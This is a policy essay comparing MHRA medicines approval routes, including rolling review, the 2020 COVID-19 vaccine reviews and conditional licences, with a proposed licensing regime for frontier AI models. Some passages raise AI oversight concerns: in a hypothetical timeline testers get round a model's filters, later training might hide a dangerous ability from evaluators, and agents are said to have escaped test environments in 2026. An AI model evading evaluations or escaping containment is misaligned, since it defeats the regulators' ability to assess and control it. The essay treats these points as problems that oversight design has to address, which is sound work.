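The quick application takes 183 days, about six months. The slow one takes 491 days, just over 16 months, although the MHRA counts only 210 of them. A third round of questions could add three months. If the company instead had to argue its case before the CHM and took the normal six months to prepare, it could wait about 20 months for a decision. A review after that would take the total past two years.

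A drug company can accept such waits because it may sell the drug for many years. The best AI models lose their lead much sooner. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index of what language models can do. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and no model has led for as long since. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that models held it for a median of about seven weeks.

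If each new leading model kept its lead for seven weeks, the lead would change three times during the quick application and ten times during the slow one. A model would usually reach British customers after better ones had appeared abroad.

This overstates the damage in one respect, because a model that has lost first place can still be useful and profitable. And if every developer had to wait equally long, none would lose ground to a rival in the British market. But British users would be about six months behind everyone else, even if every application went smoothly. Hospitals and banks would defend their networks with older models while attackers abroad used the latest ones. Customers might also have to keep using models with weaker safeguards, because AISI has found that a newer generation can be much harder to jailbreak than the one before.

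Much of the medicines timetable could be shorter for AI. A drug company may need six months to repeat a laboratory study or reanalyse a trial, whereas an AI developer can often rerun a test in days. A developer could reasonably have two or three weeks to answer questions. The regulator could also use the three months' notice to prepare its tests before the model arrives.

Trials with human volunteers are the hardest part to speed up, since the laboratory work alone took eight weeks in the 2025 biology trial. A regulator could run these trials occasionally and use quicker tests to check whether a new model was much more capable than those in the last trial. If it was, the developer would have to wait for a new trial or remove the model's ability to help with the kind of work being tested.

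### The MHRA's backlog and recovery

The MHRA has not always kept to its timetable. At the end of 2020 it began offering a 150-day assessment for good applications, but the median national application in the year to May 2023 took more than 200 days, according to Taylor (2023) in *Euro Roundup*. In June 2023 the health minister Will Quince said the agency would handle priority and good-quality applications received from January 2024 within 150 days.

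Quince's remedy included workshops to help companies write better applications, which suggests that poor applications were part of the problem. The agency had also lost its paid work for the EU's medicines regulator because of Brexit, and it had cut staff just as it took over decisions that the EU had made for Britain.

Companies now say the service has improved. Pharmacy Business reported that Medicines UK, the trade body for makers of generic drugs, welcomed the end of the backlog in early 2025. According to the trade body's latest survey, 90 per cent of applications are approved within 12 months and the rest within 15, and approval times are the best in a decade.

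Meanwhile, the MHRA recruited more assessors, and its total headcount rose by about a fifth, from 1,416 in 2024 to 1,693 in 2026. It also gave companies checklists for preparing applications for established medicines and, in March 2024, changed how it handles them. It is hard to tell how much each change contributed.

Companies pay a fee for each application, and fees cover most of the cost of regulating medicines. The MHRA reported a surplus for 2025–26, and its chief executive told its board in July 2026 that the agency's finances were stable again. The MHRA's *Quarter 1 2026-27* (2026) listed a consultation on future fees among the agency's plans for the following quarter.

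In September 2026 the MHRA (2026) decided all its national applications within 210 days, exceeding its target of 95 per cent. The median for established medicines was 200 days, so a typical one took nearly all the time allowed. The agency was receiving more applications and expected its median times to rise.

The September median for new active substances was only 86 days, which is surprisingly low because the standard timetable allows 90 days before the company receives its first questions. From April to June the median was 162 days, and no new active substance took less than 157. The agency approved only 39 new medicines in all of 2025–26, so a few unusual applications could change one month's median a lot. The April to June median is a better guide to what a company should expect.

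The official times also look shorter than the waits Medicines UK describes, probably because the official count leaves out clock stops. Applications that rely on a foreign regulator's decision have separate limits of 60 or 110 days.

### Staffing an AI regulator

AISI has more than 100 technical staff and the MHRA employs 1,693 people, but a frontier AI regulator would receive far fewer applications than the MHRA, which approved 921 medicines in 2025–26. The MHRA also certifies batches of vaccine, inspects factories and investigates criminals who sell illegal drugs. If each change at the top of Epoch AI's index had required an application, an AI regulator would have received about seven a year. It would also have to deal with models just behind the leaders and with new versions of approved models.

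AISI's pre-release testing is voluntary, so no law sets how long it must have with a model. One of its tests, the Zero Energy network, took five months to build. A regulator that hired staff only when applications arrived would not have tests like that ready in time.

Suitable staff are also scarce. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, discusses this problem in the United States, where a draft bill in the House of Representatives implied about $100 million a year for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Khan, of the Institute for Security + Technology, an American research organisation, argues that computing power for tests is comparatively cheap and that the main costs are experts, whom AI companies can pay more, and secure facilities for classified work.

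Many of those experts would have to come from the companies the regulator assesses, and some would later go back. Khan recommends rules on conflicts of interest and a waiting period before staff can move. A British regulator would need both, and probably higher salaries than the civil service normally pays.

Fees could cover those salaries, as they do at the MHRA, but an AI regulator would depend on very few payers. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States. If one of them supplied a fifth of the regulator's budget, it could put staff jobs at risk by threatening to leave the British market. Parliament could reduce this risk by guaranteeing the budget for several years and raising the money through a levy on developers, which should be the same whether the regulator approves or refuses their models.

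### Evidence on slow and fast approval

Critics of drug regulation argue that slow decisions kill people. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites beta blockers, drugs that treat high blood pressure and some heart conditions. The FDA approved the beta blocker propranolol three years after Europe did, then took several more years to approve it for high blood pressure. The article attributes thousands of deaths a year to these delays, but it relies on unnamed experts and does not show how they reached the figure.

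The article also notes that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models may be released and replaced within 10 to 15 months. Discovery, laboratory work and trials take up most of those years. Taylor reports that the FDA's standard target for the review itself is ten months, or six for drugs that qualify for faster review. AI critics have a stronger point if they compare a model's lifespan with the review time alone, since even six months is a long time for a frontier model.

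Better evidence comes from a 1992 American law that made drug companies pay fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers. In return, the agency agreed to decide most applications by set deadlines. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the faster approvals saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Its extreme upper limit for the loss from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons was about 56,000 years of life. On these estimates, speed did more good than harm, but the figure for harm leaves out drugs that stayed on sale after doctors discovered serious side effects.

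Deadlines may have made some FDA decisions worse. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than others to leave the market for safety reasons or receive serious new warnings. FDA staff disputed the data behind this result.

The two studies are compatible, because extra reviewers can let an agency reach the same decision sooner, while a deadline can make it decide before its reviewers have finished. Britain would get the same decisions sooner by funding an AI regulator properly, but would risk unfinished reviews if it simply set a short deadline.

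### Weighing a harmful release against a late one

A regulator can err by approving a product that turns out to be harmful or by holding back a good one. Drug officials have a strong personal reason to fear the first error more, because newspapers can name a drug that injured patients and the agency that approved it. If a good drug arrives a year late, nobody can identify the patients it would have saved. Out of Control calls these unseen deaths an "invisible graveyard".

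With AI, officials could instead come to worry more about delaying a model than about approving a harmful one. British companies would know which models their foreign competitors were using and would complain about every week of delay, but a hospital whose records were stolen might never learn which model the thief had used.

How long it makes sense to wait depends on the chance that the model has a serious flaw (*p*), the chance that more testing would find it (*d*) and the harm that the flaw would do before anyone could stop it (*H*). If each week of delay costs the public *b* in lost benefits, waiting *t* weeks is worthwhile when

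*p* × *d* × *H* > *b* × *t*

Suppose the imaginary model Alder has a 5 per cent chance of having a dangerous flaw. If the flaw exists, further tests would find it 80 per cent of the time. The flaw would cause £10 million of damage a week, and delaying Alder's release would cost the public £1 million a week.

If Alder runs on the developer's own computers and the developer can shut it down within four weeks, the flaw would do £40 million of damage. Testing would save an average of £1.6 million (0.05 × 0.8 × £40 million), which would justify a delay of less than two weeks. If the developer publishes the weights and criminals use them for two years, the damage would be £1.04 billion. Testing would then save an average of £41.6 million and justify a delay of more than 41 weeks.

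These numbers are invented. A real regulator would struggle to estimate any of them, and it couldn't give a reliable probability for a kind of harm that has never happened. But the calculation shows why the same evidence might justify a quick decision for a hosted service and a long wait for downloadable weights.

But shutting down a hosted model would come too late if someone had already used it to make a biological weapon. For dangers of that kind, *H* is enormous even if the developer acts within hours, so the regulator should wait for good evidence no matter how the developer plans to offer the model.

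### A deadline that releases the product

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff, equipment or time, the developer could release the model without penalty.

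Khan concludes that the requirement would constrain developers least when CAISI was busiest. If several companies submitted models in the same month, those that CAISI had no time to examine would reach the public with the least scrutiny. Khan also objects that the remaining controls would come too late for the worst cases, since making a developer pay in court can't undo a biological attack.

OpenAI's clause addresses a real danger, that a government could keep a model off the market indefinitely by never finishing the evaluation. Khan accepts that preventing a single government censor from deciding whether a company can release a model is a legitimate aim. The deadline also matters less in OpenAI's proposal than it would under a licensing law, because developers could release a model even if CAISI finished on time and advised against it.

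Under the medicines rule, by contrast, a drug stays off the market until its assessment is finished, even if the assessment is late. When the MHRA fell behind in 2023, companies lost sales and patients waited for new drugs. Under a clause like OpenAI's, any drug whose assessment ran past 210 days could have gone on sale before the assessors had finished. Few people would accept that for a medicine, even though most of those drugs would probably have been safe.

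Khan suggests extending the deadline for a limited time instead of granting permission automatically when it expires. Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI and proposed a system, modelled on American aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse a release.

Britain could combine a time-limited extension with the medicines rule that a missed deadline never counts as approval. The regulator would have to explain publicly why it was late and what it still needed to test. If it missed the extended deadline, the developer could ask a court to order a decision within a fixed number of days. Ministers would have to report repeated delays to Parliament, because the budget they control is the most common cause. A developer releasing downloadable weights would have to wait for approval, however late the regulator was.

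## Reviewing evidence during development: rolling review and the COVID-19 vaccines

If a regulator starts work only when a product is finished, the company must then wait for the whole assessment. The MHRA shortens this wait for some drug companies through rolling review, which lets them send evidence in stages while their trials are still running. It used rolling review in 2020 for the first two COVID-19 vaccines authorised in the UK. An AI regulator could similarly examine a model while the developer is still training it.

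### The MHRA's rolling review route

Rolling review is open to drugs with a new active substance and to biosimilars, which are close copies of existing biological medicines. A company can submit the manufacturing, laboratory and clinical modules of its dossier separately or together. The MHRA's *Guidance note on new assessment routes* says each module should be nearly complete when submitted, so that assessors don't have to review several drafts.

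According to the MHRA's *Rolling review for marketing authorisation applications*, assessors have 60 days to examine each module and may consult the CHM or other specialists. They then send the company a written summary, which it can use to update the module before the final application. The company pays a fee for each phase.

In the final phase, the company submits the complete application. It contains the updated modules, a plan for managing the drug's risks and any evidence the assessors have not yet seen, which may include the main clinical trials. The assessors have 60 days to review it. If they have questions, they pause the review period until the company replies, and then have another 40 days to reach a decision.

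The assessment therefore takes 100 days after the last evidence arrives, compared with 210 under the standard timetable. If a company sends three modules one after another, the assessors may spend 180 days on them before the final 100, so the total assessment time doesn't fall. The company still gains, because most of those 180 days pass while it is waiting for its own trial results.

Rolling review doesn't lower the standard for approval. Regulation 58 applies to the complete application as it would to any other, and a favourable summary of one module is not an approval. Assessors who were satisfied with the animal studies in March can still refuse the drug in December if the clinical trial fails.

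### The Pfizer/BioNTech review

In 2020 the MHRA worked faster and less formally than this timetable sets out. Its public assessment reports show what it did and when, as do the minutes of its advisers, a group of outside doctors and scientists who examined the benefits and risks of COVID-19 vaccines for the CHM.

The group discussed what would count as success before it saw any results. According to the Commission on Human Medicines' *Minutes of the meeting held on Tuesday 29th September 2020* (2020), the group thought a vaccine should have an estimated efficacy of at least 50 per cent, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30 per cent. It might have accepted a lower end of 20 per cent if the other evidence was good.

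Pfizer's data began to arrive on 1 October 2020, according to a freedom of information response from the MHRA. The group's minutes of 28 October show that the assessors had reports ready on the animal studies and on early results from the first trials in people. The group sent back questions, including where the vaccine travelled in the body and why the company had injected rats in a vein when people would receive the vaccine in a muscle. Pfizer was still counting infections in the large trial at the time.

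On 17 November 2020 the Department of Health and Social Care asked the MHRA to authorise a temporary supply of the vaccine. The group's minutes show that on 18 November, the day Pfizer announced that the trial had reached its final total of 170 infections, the group was reviewing interim results based on 94. The MHRA had also sent the company 36 questions. By 24 November, according to that day's minutes, the MHRA had all the clinical data it could reasonably expect for a temporary authorisation but was still waiting for answers about the animal studies.

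The most serious remaining problem was with the manufacturing evidence. The company's limits for the two batches intended for Britain were so wide that assessors could not tell whether those batches matched the doses in the trial. The company wanted a six-month shelf life but had supplied only two weeks of stability data, for one of the batches. In its minutes of 27 November 2020, the group called the outstanding quality issues "critical", though it was ready to support the vaccine on the clinical evidence.

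Some of the advisers discussed manufacturing with Pfizer and BioNTech staff the next day, a Saturday. On Monday 30 November the CHM recommended the vaccine, with conditions. The MHRA's *Summary of the Public Assessment Report for COVID-19 Vaccine Pfizer/BioNTech* dates the authorisation to 1 December, and the agency announced it on 2 December. The decision came 61 days after the first data and 13 days after Pfizer announced its final count. It covered one identified batch, and the MHRA had to approve each later batch separately.

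### The Oxford/AstraZeneca review

AstraZeneca sent its data between 24 September and 29 December 2020, according to the MHRA's *Conditions of Authorisation for COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca (Regulation 174)*. The expert group considered the animal studies first. Its minutes of 14 October record two potentially serious concerns that it wanted the company to address: whether the vaccine could make a later infection worse, and whether the immune response might wear out.

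By 10 November the assessors were working on three sets of manufacturing data and one of animal data but had received no clinical results, according to the group's minutes of that day. The main results, from an interim analysis, appeared in *The Lancet* on 8 December (Cambridge Network, *AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine authorised for emergency supply in the UK*). The group met on 22, 24 and 29 December, and the authorisation followed on 30 December, 97 days after the first data arrived and one day after the last.

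| Stage | Pfizer/BioNTech | Oxford/AstraZeneca |
|---|---|---|
| First data reach the MHRA | 1 October | 24 September |
| Experts discuss the animal studies | 28 October | 14 October |
| Experts discuss the first clinical data | 28 October | After 10 November |
| Main trial results | 18 November (company announcement) | 8 December (published in *The Lancet*) |
| MHRA announces authorisation | 2 December | 30 December |

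The EU's medicines regulator also used rolling review for the Pfizer vaccine, but its review led to a marketing authorisation on 21 December instead of a temporary one. Rolling review can lead to either kind of approval because it changes when regulators look at the evidence without changing how much evidence the law requires.

### What else made the vaccines fast

A rough comparison suggests that starting early explains only part of the speed. If the MHRA had begun a standard 210-day assessment on 18 November, the decision would have been due on 16 June 2021. Under the present rolling review timetable, a 100-day final phase starting on the same date would have ended on 26 February 2021. The actual decision came on 1 December 2020, 87 days before that. Both hypothetical dates exclude any clock stops, which would have made them later.

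Some of the rest came from extra effort. The expert group met six times between 18 and 28 November, including on two Saturdays, and the MHRA was receiving new data from Pfizer every day. In the MHRA's *UK medicines regulator gives approval for first UK COVID-19 vaccine*, chief executive June Raine said staff had worked "around the clock". The temporary authorisation also helped by letting the MHRA approve one batch while Pfizer was still gathering evidence about its manufacturing process.

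Vaccine developers also saved time before the final assessment, in ways that would have helped under an ordinary review. Pfizer ran phases 2 and 3 as one trial. AstraZeneca's results came from four trials in Britain, Brazil and South Africa that overlapped instead of running one after another.

High infection rates shortened the trials. Pfizer's researchers had to wait for a set number of participants to catch COVID-19, and so many people in the United States, Argentina and Brazil caught it that the trial reached its target while sites in Germany, Turkey and South Africa were only beginning to recruit. At half the infection rate, reaching the target would have taken about twice as long. An AI regulator could hire more testers, but it could not make rare disasters happen often enough to measure.

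Early manufacturing saved time after the decision. By 24 November Pfizer had made two batches for Britain totalling about 135,000 vials, or roughly 676,000 doses at five per vial. But the company was still changing its manufacturing process, which is partly why assessors found it hard to compare these batches with the trial doses. Early production can also put pressure on a regulator. The experts still had serious questions when the labels were already final and the NHS was preparing to start vaccinating on 30 November. The dates alone can't show whether this affected the decision.

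### A rolling review for AI models

No UK law provides for a rolling review of AI models, but a licensing law could include one. Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. A regulator could test these long before the model was finished. The regulator would need to decide which evidence it could assess early and which had to come from the final model.

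| When | Evidence | What the regulator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Before or during training | Protection against theft, the plan for capability evaluations and the design of the safeguards | Inspect the security, choose the tests and pass marks, and try the filters on an older model |
| At checkpoints | Early results on dangerous tasks, and attempts to get round the filters | Find out which abilities need closer study and build harder tests |
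| On the final model | Full capability evaluations, tests of the safeguards, and the model's behaviour as an agent | Decide whether to approve the release |

The regulator should agree the evaluation plan first, just as the vaccine experts discussed their efficacy threshold before they saw the results. This would stop a developer from running many tests and then choosing the ones that made its model look safest.

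Inspectors also have to review security early, because a thief could steal a checkpoint before training ends. They can check who can copy the weights, and how quickly the developer would notice an intruder, without knowing how capable the final model will be.

Checkpoint tests would mainly help the regulator prepare. If a half-trained model already beat the existing tests, the regulator would have time to make a harder one before the developer applied for approval. The regulator might also learn that it needed a new trial with human volunteers, which takes too long to leave until training ends.

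Test results from a checkpoint could not count as a pass, because a checkpoint is a different model from the one the public will use, whereas Pfizer's animal studies tested the same vaccine that people later received. An AI regulator would therefore have more left to do in the final phase than a drug regulator has. It would also have to consider all the evidence together, because small problems can add up. On 27 November 2020 the vaccine experts warned about the cumulative effect of several small gaps in the data. Similarly, an AI model might be slightly more capable than expected while its filters were slightly weaker.

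### A timetable for one model

Suppose the developer of the imaginary model Alder starts training it in January 2028. The law gives the regulator 21 days for each early review. The final phase consists of 14 days of review, a clock stop, and then 7 more days of review.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 January | The developer submits its security measures and evaluation plan, and starts training |
| 31 January | The regulator replies that too many employees can copy the weights |
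| 3 April | The regulator receives the first checkpoint |
| 24 April | It reports that Alder completes 3 of the 10 stages of a simulated cyber attack |
| 5 June | The regulator receives a second checkpoint, with the planned filters |
| 26 June | It reports that Alder completes 7 stages and that testers got round the filters |
| 3 July | Training is over, and the developer submits the final model and complete dossier |
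| 17 July | The regulator sends questions and stops the clock |
| 24 July | The developer replies and the clock restarts |
| 31 July | The regulator decides |

With rolling review, the developer waits four weeks after submitting the final model. If the regulator had instead started on 3 July and carried out the three 21-day reviews one after another before the final phase, the decision would have come on 2 October. Rolling review would therefore save nine weeks, which is longer than the best model usually keeps its lead. But a regulator with enough staff could have done the three reviews at the same time, which would reduce the saving to three weeks.

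### When later training changes the model

The final weeks of training can make a model much better at particular tasks. Suppose Alder's developer adds a large set of programming exercises in late June, and the finished model completes all 10 stages of the simulated attack. The June report would be out of date, but the inspection of the developer's security would still be useful.

The regulator should repeat a core set of tests on every final model and publish in advance how large a change would reopen an earlier review. In Alder's case, it might keep the clock stopped on 17 July and spend 21 days studying the new ability and the filters. The last seven days would then start on 7 August, and the decision would come on 14 August, two weeks later than planned. If the developer changed the weights again during the final phase, the regulator should restart that phase, because otherwise it might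 approve a model that nobody had tested.

A worrying result at a checkpoint should carry more weight than a reassuring one. If an early version of Alder could help with a biological weapon and the final version refused, later training might only have hidden the ability. The regulator should assume the ability was still there unless its own testers had tried and failed to bring it back, including by fine-tuning the model. If the early version lacked the ability, the final model would still need a full test.

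Vaccine makers face a milder version of this problem. Pfizer changed its factories and increased its batch sizes during development, so it had to compare the new batches with those used in the trial to show that the vaccine had stayed the same. An AI developer keeps training because it wants the model to change, so a regulator should expect to reopen some reviews. AstraZeneca had to submit manufacturing changes to the MHRA for approval. An AI developer could similarly be required to report major changes to its training plan during the review, so that the regulator could prepare new tests.

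### Testing models that the public does not have

For a rolling review, an AI regulator would need access to models before their safeguards were ready. AISI now gets such access only when developers agree. Testing these models could be dangerous, since agents escaped from test environments in 2026. The regulator could run its tests on the developer's computers, disconnected from the internet, so that the weights never left the building. It would need to control those computers during the tests, or the developer might record any secret tests.

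The National Institute for Biological Standards and Control, part of the MHRA, independently tested each batch of Pfizer's vaccine before the NHS could use it, so the MHRA did not rely only on the company's own results. An AI regulator would similarly need its own testers and enough computing power to check a developer's results.

A longer review also gives people more chances to leak information. In September 2020 the MHRA decided to use code names for the vaccines where possible. The expert group's papers were confidential, and its members were not allowed to record meetings or take screenshots. According to the MHRA's *FOI 21/1158* (2022), the agency published its usual report after the approval decision, leaving out confidential information. The group's minutes are now public too, with some names blacked out.

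An AI regulator could copy these rules, but it would have more to protect. A rival that obtained a vaccine dossier would still need a factory to make the vaccine, whereas someone who stole Alder's weights could use the model almost immediately. The regulator should therefore leave the weights with the developer whenever it can.

### Keeping the assessors independent

Assessors who advise a developer for six months may find it hard to reject its model. They have told the company how to improve its safeguards, so a refusal could look like a failure of their own advice. They may also come to like the people they work with.

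For the vaccines, the MHRA's assessors had to present their findings to the outside expert group, which then advised the CHM. Full members of the group could not have a current personal interest in a company developing a COVID-19 vaccine or have worked on developing one themselves. One invited expert stood down in October 2020 after becoming a temporary consultant for the drug company GSK. The MHRA withdrew from the government's Vaccine Taskforce, which was buying vaccines, to avoid appearing to judge a product it had helped choose.

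These protections had limits. The group's chair also sat on the CHM during the 2020 reviews, according to his statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), so the two bodies were not fully separate. Two members of the group had volunteered in Oxford's vaccine trial, and another had chaired the committee that awarded the vaccine funding. All three had declared these connections, and the MHRA let them take part.

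Frontier AI experts with no ties to developers would be even harder to find, and banning anyone who had ever worked on a frontier model might leave too few. A regulator could bar experts with current financial interests from the decision but let them answer technical questions, as the vaccine group did with some invited experts. It should also give the final decision to staff who had not advised the developer during training, and publish the independent experts' advice so that outsiders could see when the regulator had ignored it.

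### Models that never reach the market

The regulator would review some models that developers later decided not to release, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. The medicines route limits this wasted work by charging companies for each phase and asking for nearly complete modules. An AI regulator could also charge for each review and limit how many checkpoints it would examine, to keep developers from using it as a free testing service.

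The regulator's work on an abandoned model might still be worthwhile. The regulator could reuse the tests on the next model, and what it learned would help it predict what other developers were about to achieve. If the law required permission for risky internal uses, the regulator would need much of the same evidence even for a model the developer had decided not to sell.

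## Approving on incomplete evidence: temporary, conditional and staged authorisation

Rolling review starts the regulator's work earlier, but the company still has to finish its evidence before it can sell the product. Medicines law also has three routes that let people use a product while important evidence is missing, each with limits on the company. In 2026 the MHRA proposed another route for rare diseases, and an independent commission proposed one for AI in healthcare.

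In December 2020 the MHRA allowed the first COVID-19 vaccines to be supplied as unlicensed medicines, under temporary authorisations. It licensed them months later, through conditional marketing authorisations. People easily confuse these permissions, and many accounts wrongly say that Britain licensed the vaccines in December 2020.

| Vaccine | Temporary authorisation | Conditional marketing authorisation |
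|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | 1 December 2020 | 9 July 2021 |
| Oxford/AstraZeneca | 30 December 2020 | 24 June 2021 |
| Moderna | 8 January 2021 | 31 March 2021 |

The 2021 licences covered only Great Britain. Until 2025 a company that wanted a conditional licence for Northern Ireland had to use the EU's procedure, according to the MHRA's *Conditional marketing authorisations, exceptional circumstances MAs, scientific advice*. A fourth vaccine, from Janssen, received a conditional licence in May 2021 without first getting a temporary authorisation.

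### Temporary authorisation in an emergency

Regulation 174 falls under the heading *Exceptions to requirement for marketing authorisation etc*, so a vaccine supplied under it remains unlicensed. The original text, *Supply in response to spread of pathogenic agents etc*, covers the "suspected or confirmed" spread of pathogens, toxins, chemical agents or nuclear radiation that may harm people. Because suspicion is enough, the licensing authority does not have to wait for proof of spread.

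The regulation contains no procedure for a company to apply. The Department of Health and Social Care requested authorisation for the Pfizer vaccine, and its Secretary of State also shared the legal power to grant that request. This made the independent advice of the Commission on Human Medicines more important.

Ministers added regulation 174A to *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012* on 17 October 2020, about six weeks before the first vaccine decision. It lets the licensing authority attach conditions to a temporary authorisation. If a supplier breaches one, the authorisation no longer covers that supply and the ordinary ban applies again. The same happens if someone supplies the product for a use other than the recommended one, so doctors lose their usual freedom to prescribe off-label. For Pfizer's vaccine, the MHRA also had to approve each batch.

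Neither regulation sets a maximum length for a temporary authorisation. The authority has to decide when the emergency no longer justifies it, and a company that wants to keep supplying its medicine afterwards needs a licence.

People who supply an unlicensed medicine at the state's request also get some protection from being sued. The law firm Blake Morgan explains that it would be unfair to hold manufacturers and health workers responsible for the results. Under regulation 174A, a breach of conditions removes this protection only if a reasonable expert would consider the breach serious enough, and people who were not responsible for the breach stay protected. But Blake Morgan notes that a manufacturer can still be liable under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 if its product is defective.

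### Conditional marketing authorisation

A conditional marketing authorisation is a real licence, granted under regulation 50I, for a medicine whose clinical evidence is incomplete. It is meant for serious or life-threatening diseases and for public health emergencies. The MHRA requires the company to show that:

- the benefits of the medicine outweigh its risks on the evidence so far;
- the company is likely to be able to supply full clinical data after approval;
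- the medicine meets an unmet medical need;
- the benefit of making it available now is greater than the risk from the missing data.

There is an unmet need if the UK has no satisfactory authorised treatment for the condition, or if the new medicine would be a major improvement on existing ones.

Under the first requirement, a company must have enough evidence for assessors to conclude that the drug does more good than harm, although they may be less certain than usual. It submits the same kind of dossier as for a full licence and explains which studies are under way and when they will finish. The MHRA decides during the assessment whether the drug qualifies for this route.

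The licence lasts one year and the company can apply to renew it annually. It comes with "specific obligations", such as completing a trial by a certain date. Once the company has met them and the full data confirm that the benefits still outweigh the risks, the MHRA can convert the licence into a standard one.

The British scheme closely resembles an older European one, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 507/2006* (2006). The European scheme has almost the same four tests but is stricter about what evidence may be missing. Outside an emergency, only the clinical part of the dossier can be incomplete. The laboratory studies and manufacturing evidence must be finished, so the remaining doubt is about how the drug performs in patients.

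Under the European rules, the company must report on its progress and apply for renewal at least six months before the licence expires, which in the first year means by the halfway point. If it applies on time, the licence stays valid until officials decide, even if they are late. The regulator publishes the obligations and their deadlines, and the leaflet in the box must tell patients that the approval is conditional.

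### When full evidence will never exist

Some companies can't promise full data later, because the disease is too rare for a large trial or because the trial would be unethical. In 2022 the EU authorised tecovirimat as a smallpox treatment although nobody had tested it on people with smallpox. The disease has been eradicated and researchers could not deliberately infect volunteers, so the evidence of effectiveness came from animals.

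The UK can license a medicine in "exceptional circumstances" under regulation 60 of *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012*. The company must show that it cannot provide comprehensive data on how well the medicine works and how safe it is in normal use. As a condition of the licence, the licensing authority can require the company to report serious adverse reactions and take other specified steps when they occur. The authority reviews the conditions, and whether the company is meeting them, at least once a year.

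Unlike a conditional licence, a licence granted under exceptional circumstances does not normally become a standard licence. The authority accepts that the evidence will remain incomplete and relies on the licence's conditions for as long as the medicine is on sale.

### How often companies finish the missing studies

A conditional licence protects patients only if the company later provides the missing evidence. The MHRA's scheme began in 2021, so other regulators have longer records.

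The American figures that Carpenter and Ezell cite concern follow-up studies in general. The FDA's closest equivalent to a conditional licence is accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug based on an early sign of benefit, such as shrinking tumours, while it runs a trial to confirm that patients do better. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department examined the 278 accelerated approvals granted since 1992. Confirmatory trials were incomplete for 104 of them, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date.

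The European Medicines Agency reviewed its first ten years of conditional licences, covering 30 medicines approved between 2006 and mid-2016. Eleven had moved to a standard licence, after about four years on average. Companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons, and 17 were still conditional, some of them approved only recently. The agency had not revoked or suspended any of the licences.

That last fact could mean that the agency chose well, or that regulators find it hard to withdraw a drug that patients already rely on. The company has little reason to finish the study quickly, because it can usually sell a conditionally licensed drug to every patient in the approved group in the meantime. Patients may also be unwilling to join a trial in which they might get a placebo if their doctor can prescribe the drug.

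Congress addressed part of this problem in December 2022, when it allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. An AI law should similarly require developers to have monitoring running and outside testers hired by the day the first customer gets access.

### The Investigational Marketing Authorisation

On 21 May 2026 the MHRA opened a consultation on a new kind of permission for rare-disease treatments, the Investigational Marketing Authorisation (IMA). The MHRA intends it for conditions that affect at most about one person in 50,000, or roughly 1,400 people in the UK, which is too few for a trial anywhere near the size of Pfizer's.

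The IMA would combine the trial permission and the licence, which companies now apply for separately. A company could start with a small trial, send in data as they arrived, and supply the therapy to more patients once it had "limited but compelling evidence". The MHRA's *Draft rare disease therapies regulatory framework* would allow the evidence to include predictive models and records from ordinary care, and would let the therapy move to a full licence where appropriate. Patients would give consent repeatedly as knowledge about the treatment changed.

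The IMA is still a proposal. The consultation closed on 30 July, and *UK Looks To Modernize Medicines And Medical Device Regulation* (Boyle and Chatzidimitriadou, 2026) notes that the full scheme would need new legislation and that the MHRA plans a formal consultation on the scheme first.

A single permission covering both testing and sale would suit AI developers, who already blur the two by releasing "previews". But the IMA depends on the consent of patients with rare diseases, who can weigh a doubtful treatment against having none and can change their mind. AI law could not copy this, because third parties whom an AI agent might harm have no such choice.

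### Learner plates for healthcare AI

On 10 September 2026, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body that the MHRA set up in 2025, recommended staged authorisations for new AI models in healthcare. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares these to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would first use a model under close supervision and tight limits. A model that proved safe in practice would then receive a fuller authorisation.

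The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare discussed accrediting healthcare providers that could show a high level of "AI readiness" so that they could offer new systems earlier, according to its *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission into the Regulation of AI* (2026). According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the Commission's final report kept the idea of using well-prepared providers, with extra risk controls while the evidence accumulated.

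The government accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations on 6 October (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI*, 2026), but this did not create the new pathway. Burges Salmon reports that the MHRA has committed to "exploring" staged authorisation and that the response makes no immediate change to the law (*UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring*, 2026). Gowling WLG expects a fuller plan, with dates and responsibilities, by spring 2027 (*AI In Healthcare*, 2026).

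The scheme would also need a licence that could be granted in stages, but the MHRA does not normally license devices itself. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) explains that the government's Health Bill would allow ministers to create a licensing system for medical devices, including AI, in which the MHRA might assess products directly. Later regulations would set the details. The system would cover a general-purpose model only if the model counted as a medical device.

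### How OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra

A developer can also release a model in stages without a law requiring it. OpenAI did so with GPT-6 Astra, the model it had placed at its "Critical" level for cyber security. It released the model to selected organisations first, on 3 September 2026, and planned to reach paying ChatGPT customers within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers and said it would widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

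OpenAI's release of Astra had two features of a good conditional approval. The company chose who could use the most dangerous abilities, and it still sold the rest of the model to everyone else. A regulator that could only approve or reject Astra as a whole would have had to either expose the public to those abilities or deny people a useful product.

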